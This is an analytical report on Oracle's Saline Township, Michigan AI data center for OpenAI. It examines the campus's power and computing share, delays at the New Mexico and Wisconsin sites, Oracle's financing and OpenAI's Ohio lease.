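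| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | 1.4 GW | 2.9 million | Grid | December 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW | 1.2 GW | 2.5 million | On-site, type unknown | September 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Unknown | Under 0.3 GW | Under 0.3 million | Grid | Late 2025 | Unknown |

Abilene's November 2026 date is an estimate. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September 10, and Epoch AI judged from the pace of earlier ones that the last two would be running by the start of November. Lordstown is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, and Epoch AI could see no large data center under construction there in April. The town has banned future data centers, so the site may never add much computing capacity.

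In the April figures, Saline accounted for about 15 percent of the planned facility power at all seven sites and 20 percent at the four new Oracle sites in Shackelford County, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. In the newer estimates, its share is about 14 percent for the whole program and still close to 20 percent for the four Oracle sites. Its share of the program's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, is slightly higher at 16 percent because Abilene has older chips.

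Saline stands out more for its power supply, as the largest of the sites that rely on the public grid. The only larger campuses, Shackelford County and New Mexico, need their own power plants. In New Mexico, the developer switched its plan between April and July from two gas-fired systems to Bloom Energy fuel cells, an installation that Epoch AI calls one of the largest of its kind in the world. Building a power supply of that size can delay a campus even when the buildings are ready, and New Mexico had delays later in 2026.

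### "The future of AI in the United States"

When the companies announced the campus's financing in April 2026, their announcement, which Bank of America (2026) also published, described the project as a sign of the partners' dedication to Michigan and to American AI in general. Michigan Public reported that Oracle had said the data center would power "the future of AI in the United States", a stronger claim than that sentence in the announcement makes.

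Saline's projected computing capacity is nearly twice that of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center by that measure in late 2026. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The full Saline campus would equal about 14 percent of the AI computing capacity that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. One of its three buildings would have almost as much capacity as all eight at Abilene.

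But Saline won't be finished until 2028, and other companies are building too. Saline is not among the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The fifth-largest has 1,531 MW of planned IT power, over 50 percent more than Saline. The largest, Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW.

The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power in late 2026, and Saline would add about 6 percent to that. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold slightly less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 percent. Saline's share of the world total would therefore be closer to 3 percent, and lower by the time it opens. The tracked sites include some outside the United States, though most of the large ones are American.

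Oracle's phrase is closer to the truth for OpenAI alone. Magouyrk said in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, at Abilene, which then had at most about 764,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Saline would have almost four times as many, or nearly three times as many if Oracle met the early 2028 target with older chips. Either amount would be enough to train a much larger model or serve many more users. But OpenAI should also have the New Mexico and Shackelford County sites by then, and both would be larger.

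### The reported slip from 2027 to 2028

On December 12, 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed completing some of its data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of labor and material shortages. Bloomberg did not name the sites. Oracle denied the report, saying that none of the sites needed to meet its contract were late and that all its milestones were on track.

The two statements are at least partly compatible, because Oracle could have delayed a site past its own earlier target and still expected to meet its contract dates, especially if it had lined up more capacity than it owed. Since the contract is secret, nobody outside the companies can tell which dates OpenAI could enforce.

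There is little evidence that Saline was one of the delayed sites. Oracle had signed contracts with DTE in October that called for full power in December 2027, and the following spring ENR and Bridge Michigan still reported that construction would end in late 2027. The contracts let Oracle postpone the load by a year, so it could have moved Saline to 2028 without renegotiating them. The main evidence for a delay is Blue Owl's reported worry that the campus would be late.

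Epoch AI's table gives late 2028 for all four new Oracle sites, but two of those dates only weakly support Bloomberg. For New Mexico, a stormwater permit gives the end of 2027 as the expected finish date, and Epoch AI added a year to be cautious. For Saline, it used the latest date that DTE's contract allows.

The state filings for Shackelford County are better evidence. They put the end of construction for the last building in May 2028, and Oracle would then need several months to install the computers. Epoch AI's date for the Wisconsin campus comes from an environmental analysis for the site. So at least two Oracle campuses seem to have plans that run into 2028, whether or not Oracle once hoped to finish them sooner.

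Even finishing by late 2028 would be demanding for Oracle. The four campuses need about 5 GW of IT power. If the first building opened in August 2027 and the last at the end of 2028, Oracle would have to bring about 300 MW into service every month for well over a year on these campuses alone. Between the beginning of June and September 10, 2026, it delivered 850 MW to all its AI customers, or about 250 MW a month, which was already almost three times as much as in the quarter before. An early start at Saline would ease the pace, because the campus could take a fifth of the computers before the rush at the end of 2028.

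### What dropping the Abilene expansion changed

After Oracle and OpenAI dropped the 600 MW expansion near Abilene in March 2026, Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site with the same developer, Crusoe, according to Epoch AI.

The effect of losing the expansion on Saline depends on whether the 4.5-gigawatt agreement refers to IT power or facility power. Oracle's later statements strengthen the case for IT power. In September 2026, Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered 618 MW at Abilene, "75% of total capacity". He was referring to IT power, since six buildings with 103 MW of IT power each total exactly 618 MW. The same buildings can draw nearly 900 MW when cooling is included.

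The 600 MW for the expansion was probably IT power too. Epoch AI describes a plan to raise Abilene's facility power from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, an increase of 0.9 GW. Abilene's ratio of facility power to IT power is about 1.43, so 600 MW of IT power would require 0.86 GW of facility power, close to the planned increase.

If all of Oracle's September 2025 figures were IT power, they add up well. Oracle had counted over 5.5 GW for Abilene, its expansion and the three new sites. Using Epoch AI's latest estimates:

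0.82 (Abilene) + 0.60 (expansion) + 1.40 (Shackelford) + 1.75 (New Mexico) + 0.90 (Wisconsin) ≈ 5.5 GW

Excluding Abilene, which was not part of the new agreement, the total is 4.65 GW, just above the 4.5 GW that Oracle had sold to OpenAI. On these figures, Oracle could have met the agreement without Saline when it announced the campus in October. Saline's 988 MW raised the margin to over 1.1 GW.

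Dropping the expansion cut that margin by more than half. On these newer estimates, the four remaining campuses have 5.04 GW, about 0.5 GW more than the agreement requires. Without Saline, the other three would have 4.05 GW, 10 percent less than required, so Oracle needs about half of Saline's capacity to meet the agreement.

The New Mexico estimate is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI's figure of 1,750 MW equals the maximum fuel cell capacity, 2.45 GW, divided by Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.4. A campus that makes its own electricity usually needs spare generating units for repairs and breakdowns, so the computers may get less than 1,750 MW. If Oracle's figure for Abilene was facility power, its totals imply that New Mexico would supply only 1.4 GW. With only that much from New Mexico, Oracle would have needed part of Saline even with the Abilene expansion.

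If the agreement refers to facility power instead, Oracle needs Saline much less. The other three campuses are due to have about 5.7 GW by that measure, well over 4.5 GW. If Saline failed, OpenAI would still lose a gigawatt, but Oracle might not breach its contract.

Saline could also matter more at the beginning of 2028 than its share of the final total suggests. On Epoch AI's schedule, only three Shackelford buildings, with 420 MW, will be running by the end of 2027. If Oracle filled Saline as fast as DTE's contract allows, the campus would have more than twice that capacity. Even one finished building there would have 330 MW. Some buildings in New Mexico and Wisconsin may also open early, but Epoch AI gives no dates for them before the end of 2028.

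## August to December 2026: delays at other Oracle sites, Oracle's funding and OpenAI's new leases

On August 14, 2026, the company building a gas pipeline to Oracle's New Mexico campus told federal regulators that the line would open on February 1, 2027, nearly six months late, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). The campus, called Project Jupiter, is the largest that Oracle is developing for OpenAI and is to generate all of its own electricity from gas. By early October, outside researchers expected Oracle's Wisconsin campus to be late too. Together, the two sites have about two and a half times the planned power of Saline Township.

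### New Mexico: fuel cells waiting for gas

The developers originally planned to power Project Jupiter with gas turbines, backed up by diesel generators. On April 27, Oracle (2026) and BorderPlex Digital Assets, one of the developers, announced that they would instead use up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. Oracle expected the change to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, by about 92 percent. It also said construction was on schedule.

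The new design needed an updated application to the state, and public review of the application began only in June, according to Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026). The new design also left the campus just as dependent on the pipeline. At an efficiency of 50 to 55 percent, 2.45 GW of fuel cells would use 350 to 390 million of the 400 million cubic feet of gas the pipeline can carry each day. Oracle could truck in liquefied gas for a first building, but the full campus would need more than 400 truckloads a day.

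The pipeline's 17-mile route crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust. The state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March and again on July 15. She objected to the emissions and the burden on the state's water, and saw "no significant benefits for state lands". Oracle had told federal regulators in May that "time is of the essence". Garcia Richard's term ends at the end of the year, and a successor could approve the route, but crews could hardly finish the line by February 1 if permission came only in January.

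A February start would not by itself delay a campus due in 2028. Epoch AI saw structural work on the main buildings but no completed roofs in satellite images from June, so Oracle had nothing to power yet. The risk is that the pipeline will be delayed again while the buildings are being finished.

On September 24, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer, a unit of Blue Owl, citing possible delays in getting power. Such a notice formally claims that events beyond a company's control excuse it from a contract deadline or payment. Oracle wanted to put off some payments if the campus failed to open in 2028, not to leave the project. A person familiar with the matter said that Oracle can't terminate the lease under any circumstances, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). The same person said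 that the contract makes Oracle responsible for securing the power, which might make it harder for Oracle to argue that the delay was beyond its control.

Oracle pays a lower rent during development and a higher one once the campus is complete. The notice lets it pay the lower rent for longer. Blue Owl will still collect the higher rent for as many years as planned, but starting later. It has about $3 billion of equity in the project, on which it earns 9 percent a year during development and expects around 11 percent afterward. If that difference reflects the whole change in rent, a year's delay would save Oracle:

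$3 billion × (11% − 9%) = $60 million

This is very little for a company that spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment in its latest quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). The project's lenders should be largely unaffected, because Oracle is responsible for the debt costs. Oracle may have sent the notice mainly as a precaution, since many contracts require a company to report a problem promptly if it wants relief later.

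That would fit Oracle's public reply that Project Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule". Blue Owl said the notice did not change anyone's financial commitments, but Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Barron's that investors worried Oracle would have to wait longer for revenue it had already counted in its backlog. He thought Oracle had the weakest cash position of the major cloud companies, so delays would hurt it more than its rivals.

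Analysts disagreed over whether the problem would spread. Andrew Keches of Barclays told clients it had no implications for Oracle's other projects. Sean Johnstone of Goldman Sachs warned the day after the notice that permits, redesigned power systems, local opposition and weak local infrastructure were threatening construction schedules and the assumptions behind the financing. A delay in Wisconsin soon supported Johnstone's warning. 张 reports both views in *美国反对浪潮加剧！甲骨文又一巨型数据中心或因“通不了电”搁浅*, a Chinese account of that delay.

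### Wisconsin: a grid connection that started over

Vantage's Project Lighthouse campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, will draw on the public grid, as Saline will, but unlike Saline it needs a major new high-voltage line. American Transmission Company (ATC) can't start building the line until the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (PSC) approves it.

The PSC accepted ATC's application as complete in December 2025. ATC then filed 564 new or revised documents, which added possible routes and temporary bypass lines. On August 6, 2026, the PSC revoked its finding that the application was complete, according to Tomich (2026) in *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*. PSC chair Summer Strand said the number and size of the changes had made it hard for the public and the other parties to take part. The PSC closed the case on September 10 without ruling on the power line.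 Kiefer (2026) reported in *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* that ATC filed a revised application within days.

Oracle had planned to deliver capacity from the campus to its customer in the second half of 2027. Aterio, a firm that researches data centers, worked out three possible schedules after the restart. The Register reported them in early October, and ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026) summarizes its article:

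| Aterio's case | First partial power | Full 1.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Base | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Delayed | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The state's deadlines explain most of these dates. The PSC had until October 19 to decide whether the new application was complete. It then has 180 days to rule, and can extend that by another 180. After approval, ATC must give six months' notice before it starts work, and its original plan allowed about a year for construction. Without an extension, that gives:

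October 2026 + 6 months (ruling) + 6 months (notice) + 12 months (construction) = October 2028

If the PSC extends its review, the result moves to April 2029. Aterio found that the PSC had extended its review in every comparable case and had taken 355 to 358 days to rule on lines of this voltage. Aterio's "delayed" case is therefore more likely, unless the PSC rules faster or waives part of the notice period. All the dates would move again if the PSC found the second application incomplete.

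Early power would help less than it appears to in the table. Udinmwen (2026), in *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029*, puts the first partial supply at 310 MW, less than a quarter of the total. Oracle must also connect and test its equipment after the power arrives, so Aterio expects the main increase in load to begin in the first quarter of 2028, even in the base case.

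Oracle did not comment publicly on Aterio's analysis. Javier Reyes, who leads the firm's data center research, said that construction was progressing steadily and that the uncertainty was over power. Two buildings already had roofs. Epoch AI had projected full operation at the end of 2028, which is still possible in the base case but not in the delayed one.

ATC has also raised its estimate of the line's cost by about 75 percent, to between $2.48 billion and $2.72 billion, and Oracle has agreed to pay for some $1.1 billion of grid-stabilizing equipment. The PSC's rules require large customers with a credit rating below A- to post collateral, and Oracle's rating is BBB-. Oracle said it might have to post more than $7 billion, according to *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026). Oracle challenged the rules in court but dropped the case in August, Techstrong.it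 reported. When Wisconsin Watch (2026) wrote about the case that month, the utilities had not yet asked the PSC to approve an agreement on minimum transmission charges for the campus.

Saline has an advantage over the Wisconsin site because it can use DTE's spare transmission capacity and doesn't need a costly new power line across other people's land. The Michigan regulator also approved Oracle's contracts about seven weeks after DTE first filed them, without the contested hearing that Attorney General Nessel is still seeking.

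Generating electricity on site was supposed to avoid delays like Wisconsin's. Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation, more than the peak demand of any US city except New York, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. At Abilene, which uses grid power as well as its own, the first buildings were running 12 months after vertical construction began, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. The New Mexico developer didn't need a power line because it planned to generate electricity on site, but that generation required a gas line.

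### Saline's share if both sites are late

Before these problems became public, Saline was one of the smaller new Oracle campuses. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated facility power at 1.2 GW for Abilene, 2.0 GW for Shackelford County, 2.2 GW for New Mexico, 1.3 GW for Wisconsin and 1.4 GW for Saline. These are Oracle's five sites for OpenAI, and they total 8.1 GW. Saline's share is:

1.4 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 17%

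If New Mexico and Wisconsin both slip past 2028, OpenAI would have 4.6 GW at the other three sites, and Saline would supply:

1.4 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 30%

In this scenario, Saline would be no larger, but OpenAI would have 3.5 GW less capacity than it expected. Saline's higher share means OpenAI would lose a larger fraction of its capacity if something then went wrong in Michigan.

Epoch AI's newer estimates of IT power give a similar result, 17 and 31 percent. In H100-equivalents, Saline's share would rise from 19 to 38 percent. That increase is larger because Abilene, with its older chips, stays in the total.

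The scenario assumes that each site is either finished by the end of 2028 or contributes nothing, which is unlikely for campuses that open building by building. The table shows some alternatives, all based on the April figures.

| Situation at the end of 2028 | Facility power at Oracle's sites | Saline's share |
|---|---|---|
| All five sites finished | 8.1 GW | 17% |
| Only Wisconsin missing | 6.8 GW | 21% |
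| Only New Mexico missing | 5.9 GW | 24% |
| Both missing | 4.6 GW | 30% |
| Half of New Mexico and 310 MW of Wisconsin running | 6.0 GW | 23% |
| Both missing, and only half of Shackelford finished | 3.6 GW | 39% |
| Both missing, and only one of Saline's three buildings running | 3.7 GW | 13% |

A share in the low twenties seems more likely than 30 percent. The Wisconsin site should have at least some power by mid-2028, even in Aterio's delayed case. The New Mexico site is harder to predict because nobody outside the companies has published a schedule for its individual buildings. It could get gas as late as early 2028 without clearly missing its target.

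Saline could also be late. Epoch AI's date for the whole campus is December 31, 2028, so on that schedule a delay of a few weeks would exclude at least part of it from the count. The most likely causes of delay are construction and the installation of the computers. The power supply could also cause a delay, since most of the batteries still needed approval in March and Nessel's appeal covers the contract that pays for them. Oracle's lower credit rating might also require it to give DTE a letter of credit.

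Trouble at Shackelford would have the opposite effect on Saline's share. That campus also depends on its own gas generation, though Oracle says it has all its permits.

The delays matter more for the 4.5-gigawatt agreement than for the total. Before the delays, Oracle seemed to need about half of Saline to meet the agreement. If the agreement refers to IT power, Shackelford and all of Saline would together supply 2.4 GW, or 53 percent of it, leaving Oracle 2.1 GW short without New Mexico and Wisconsin. OpenAI might accept later delivery, and the secret contract may allow for it.

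### Whether Oracle can pay for the computers

Oracle also has to buy the machines. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, it spent $55.7 billion on capital projects, and its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after such spending, was minus $23.7 billion. It expected to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the next fiscal year. An analyst told Babu and Nellis in June that the funding question was getting harder.

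Oracle said at an investor day in Las Vegas on October 28 that its capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It said free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Investors had generally expected it to still be negative that year, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt. That limit excludes refinancing and a $20 billion share sale it had already completed.

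Oracle's shares rose 10.7 percent that day, after losing about 60 percent since the company's previous investor event in October 2025. The analyst Anurag Rana thought the plan would ease fears that heavy spending would continue beyond the next two years. Ehsan (2026) was more skeptical in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, calling it "another question entirely" whether the math works. Oracle (2026) kept its target of at least $225 billion in revenue for fiscal 2030, which requires growth of more than 35 percent a year.

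At the investor day, Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, said the company would add 7 GW in the coming years and have more than 10 GW in total by the end of fiscal 2028, which is May 31, 2028. The four unfinished campuses for OpenAI, including Saline, account for about 5 GW of IT power, or 7 GW of facility power, so Oracle can hardly reach that total without most of them. Epoch AI doesn't expect any of the four to be complete until late 2028, and Aterio doesn't expect full power in Wisconsin before August 2028 even in its optimistic case. Oracle may plan to move much faster than outsiders expect, or it may count buildings it has received but not yet filled with computers. If it is counting only working computers, Saline would have to be largely finished by May 2028, a little before the best estimate of mid-2028.

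Oracle raised the $20 billion within days. On November 2, it sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, raising about $9.9 billion after costs, and about $10 billion of notes due between 2029 and 2046, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). These sales and the earlier share sale completed a $40 billion plan for fiscal 2027, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

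The new notes pay between 7.00 and 8.65 percent, with the highest rate presumably on those due in 2046. Oracle's own bonds due in 2045 were yielding 6.98 percent in April, so its long-term borrowing cost had probably risen by more than 1.5 percentage points in seven months. The $14 billion of Saline bonds, sold in April at 7.5 percent, now look well timed, because borrowing the same amount at 8.65 percent would cost about $160 million more a year.

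On November 20, a minute after US markets closed, Oracle announced on X that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reproduces the post. Oracle said the financing it had outlined at the investor day was in place, including vendor financing (credit or deferred payment that a supplier, such as a chip maker, gives a customer). It called further talks with suppliers "just additional options" and said any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong", without specifying which reports it meant. Its shares rose as much as 3.3 percent in after-hours trading.

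The $40 billion is far less than the computers will cost. At Epoch AI's standard figure of $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, computers for the four unfinished campuses would cost about $131 billion, and Saline's alone may cost $27 billion. The rest must come from Oracle's operations, customers and suppliers.

Oracle's latest quarter shows how this could work. From June to August 2026, its operations brought in $23 billion in cash, and free cash flow was only minus $5 billion despite the $28.5 billion of capital spending. Oracle attributed this to strong operating income. But $23 billion is well above the $19.2 billion of total revenue that Babu and Nellis reported for the previous quarter, so much of it must have come from customers paying in advance or from Oracle taking longer to pay its bills.

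If every quarter looked like that one, Oracle would use about $30 billion by the end of November 2027, when it expects its cash flow to turn positive, so the $40 billion would be enough. If the advance payments stopped, Oracle would need much more. Its operations brought in about $8 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. To stay within its spending plan for fiscal 2027, Oracle would spend around $22 billion in each remaining quarter. At those rates, it would be short by $14 billion a quarter, or $70 billion over the five quarters before its target date. This test is deliberately harsh, since Oracle's cloud business has grown a lot in the past year, but it shows that "fully funded" depends on customers and suppliers as much as on the November sale.

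Oracle's $20 billion limit applies to money from the capital markets, so it doesn't cover credit from suppliers or new leases. Oracle has not said how much supplier credit it has or which suppliers are providing it. The prepayments and customer-owned chips in Oracle's newer contracts may not help at Saline, because the OpenAI agreement dates from July 2025. Oracle may have to buy most of the campus's chips itself, with or without credit from the chipmaker.

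The delayed sites are a risk to this plan too. If New Mexico and Wisconsin were both missing, Oracle would lack 2.1 GW, worth about $28 billion a year in revenue at the OpenAI agreement's average price. Its cash flow would fall by less than that, because it would save some money by buying chips and power later. Still, $28 billion is nearly as much as the free cash flow Oracle has promised for fiscal 2029, which begins in June 2028. An early opening at Saline would bring in money when Oracle most needs it.

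In the November statement, Oracle described Abilene as nearly complete and Shackelford as its next gigawatt-scale campus, with the handover of Nvidia Vera Rubin racks on track "for the coming weeks". It did not mention Michigan, New Mexico or Wisconsin. The omission is weak evidence of trouble at Saline, because the campus wasn't due to draw power until January 2027 and Oracle was describing sites that had chips or were about to get them.

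The handover at Shackelford could mean that Nvidia is delivering the racks or that Oracle is passing working racks to OpenAI, which would be a much later stage. Either way, Shackelford would have new chips before February 2027, when construction on its first building is due to end according to state filings. It should therefore be the first test of how quickly Oracle can install Vera Rubin chips, which may also go into Saline's first building. Oracle has not said which chips Saline will get or when they will arrive.

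### OpenAI's Ohio lease

Meanwhile, OpenAI was arranging to get much more computing without Oracle. On August 17, 2026, it announced a 20-year lease on a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is building at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. The plan calls for at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, including a $33 billion power plant (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus is separate from the small Stargate site in Lordstown. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW of computing in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032.

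OpenAI is the tenant in Ohio, so it will owe the rent itself, whereas Oracle owes it in Saline Township. SB Energy has Nvidia's backing instead of Oracle's, covering the first 4.25 GW. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia has agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy finds no other tenant. If SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly pay the difference, up to $105 billion. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. Nvidia has an interest in the campus because the site is to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its products.

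The arrangement suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay isn't yet enough to finance a campus of this size, but that companies other than Oracle can back that promise. OpenAI also rents computing from Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, and SoftBank's site in Milam County, Texas, should add 857 MW of IT power.

The table adds the Ohio campus to Epoch AI's April figures for the Stargate sites and leaves out Lordstown because it is small. The shares are approximate because the table mixes planned computing capacity with planned power generation.

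| What counts toward OpenAI's total | Planned power | Saline's share |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate sites from the April survey | 9.3 GW | 15% |
| The same sites plus Ohio's first 800 MW, end of 2028 | 10.1 GW | 14% |
| The same, with New Mexico and Wisconsin missing | 6.6 GW | 21% |
| All sites with the whole Ohio campus, around 2032 | 19.3 GW | 7% |

The Ohio lease thus barely changes Saline's share in 2028, but would halve it by 2032 if SB Energy built everything it has planned. That is far from certain, because the Ohio campus needs a power plant about four times as large as the fuel cell installation in New Mexico. A delay in Ohio would keep Saline's share higher for longer.

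These percentages would be lower if they included Microsoft and the other cloud companies, which don't publish how many gigawatts they supply to OpenAI. Contract values give only a rough estimate of Saline's share, because the contracts may run for different periods and Microsoft's covers more than AI chips. OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and more than $300 billion from Oracle. The $66 billion to $92 billion that it might pay for Saline's computing over five years is between 12 and 17 percent of the two contracts combined, and less if Amazon's and CoreWeave's contracts are included.

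The Ohio lease may affect Saline most after OpenAI's current contract with Oracle ends, probably in 2031 or 2032, just as SB Energy is due to finish the Ohio campus. OpenAI will then owe rent in Ohio for many more years, whether or not it uses the space, but can leave Saline by not renewing. It would therefore have good reason to fill Ohio first. Oracle must pay rent in Saline Township into the 2040s, so it would need either enough demand from OpenAI to fill both campuses or another customer to take OpenAI's place.
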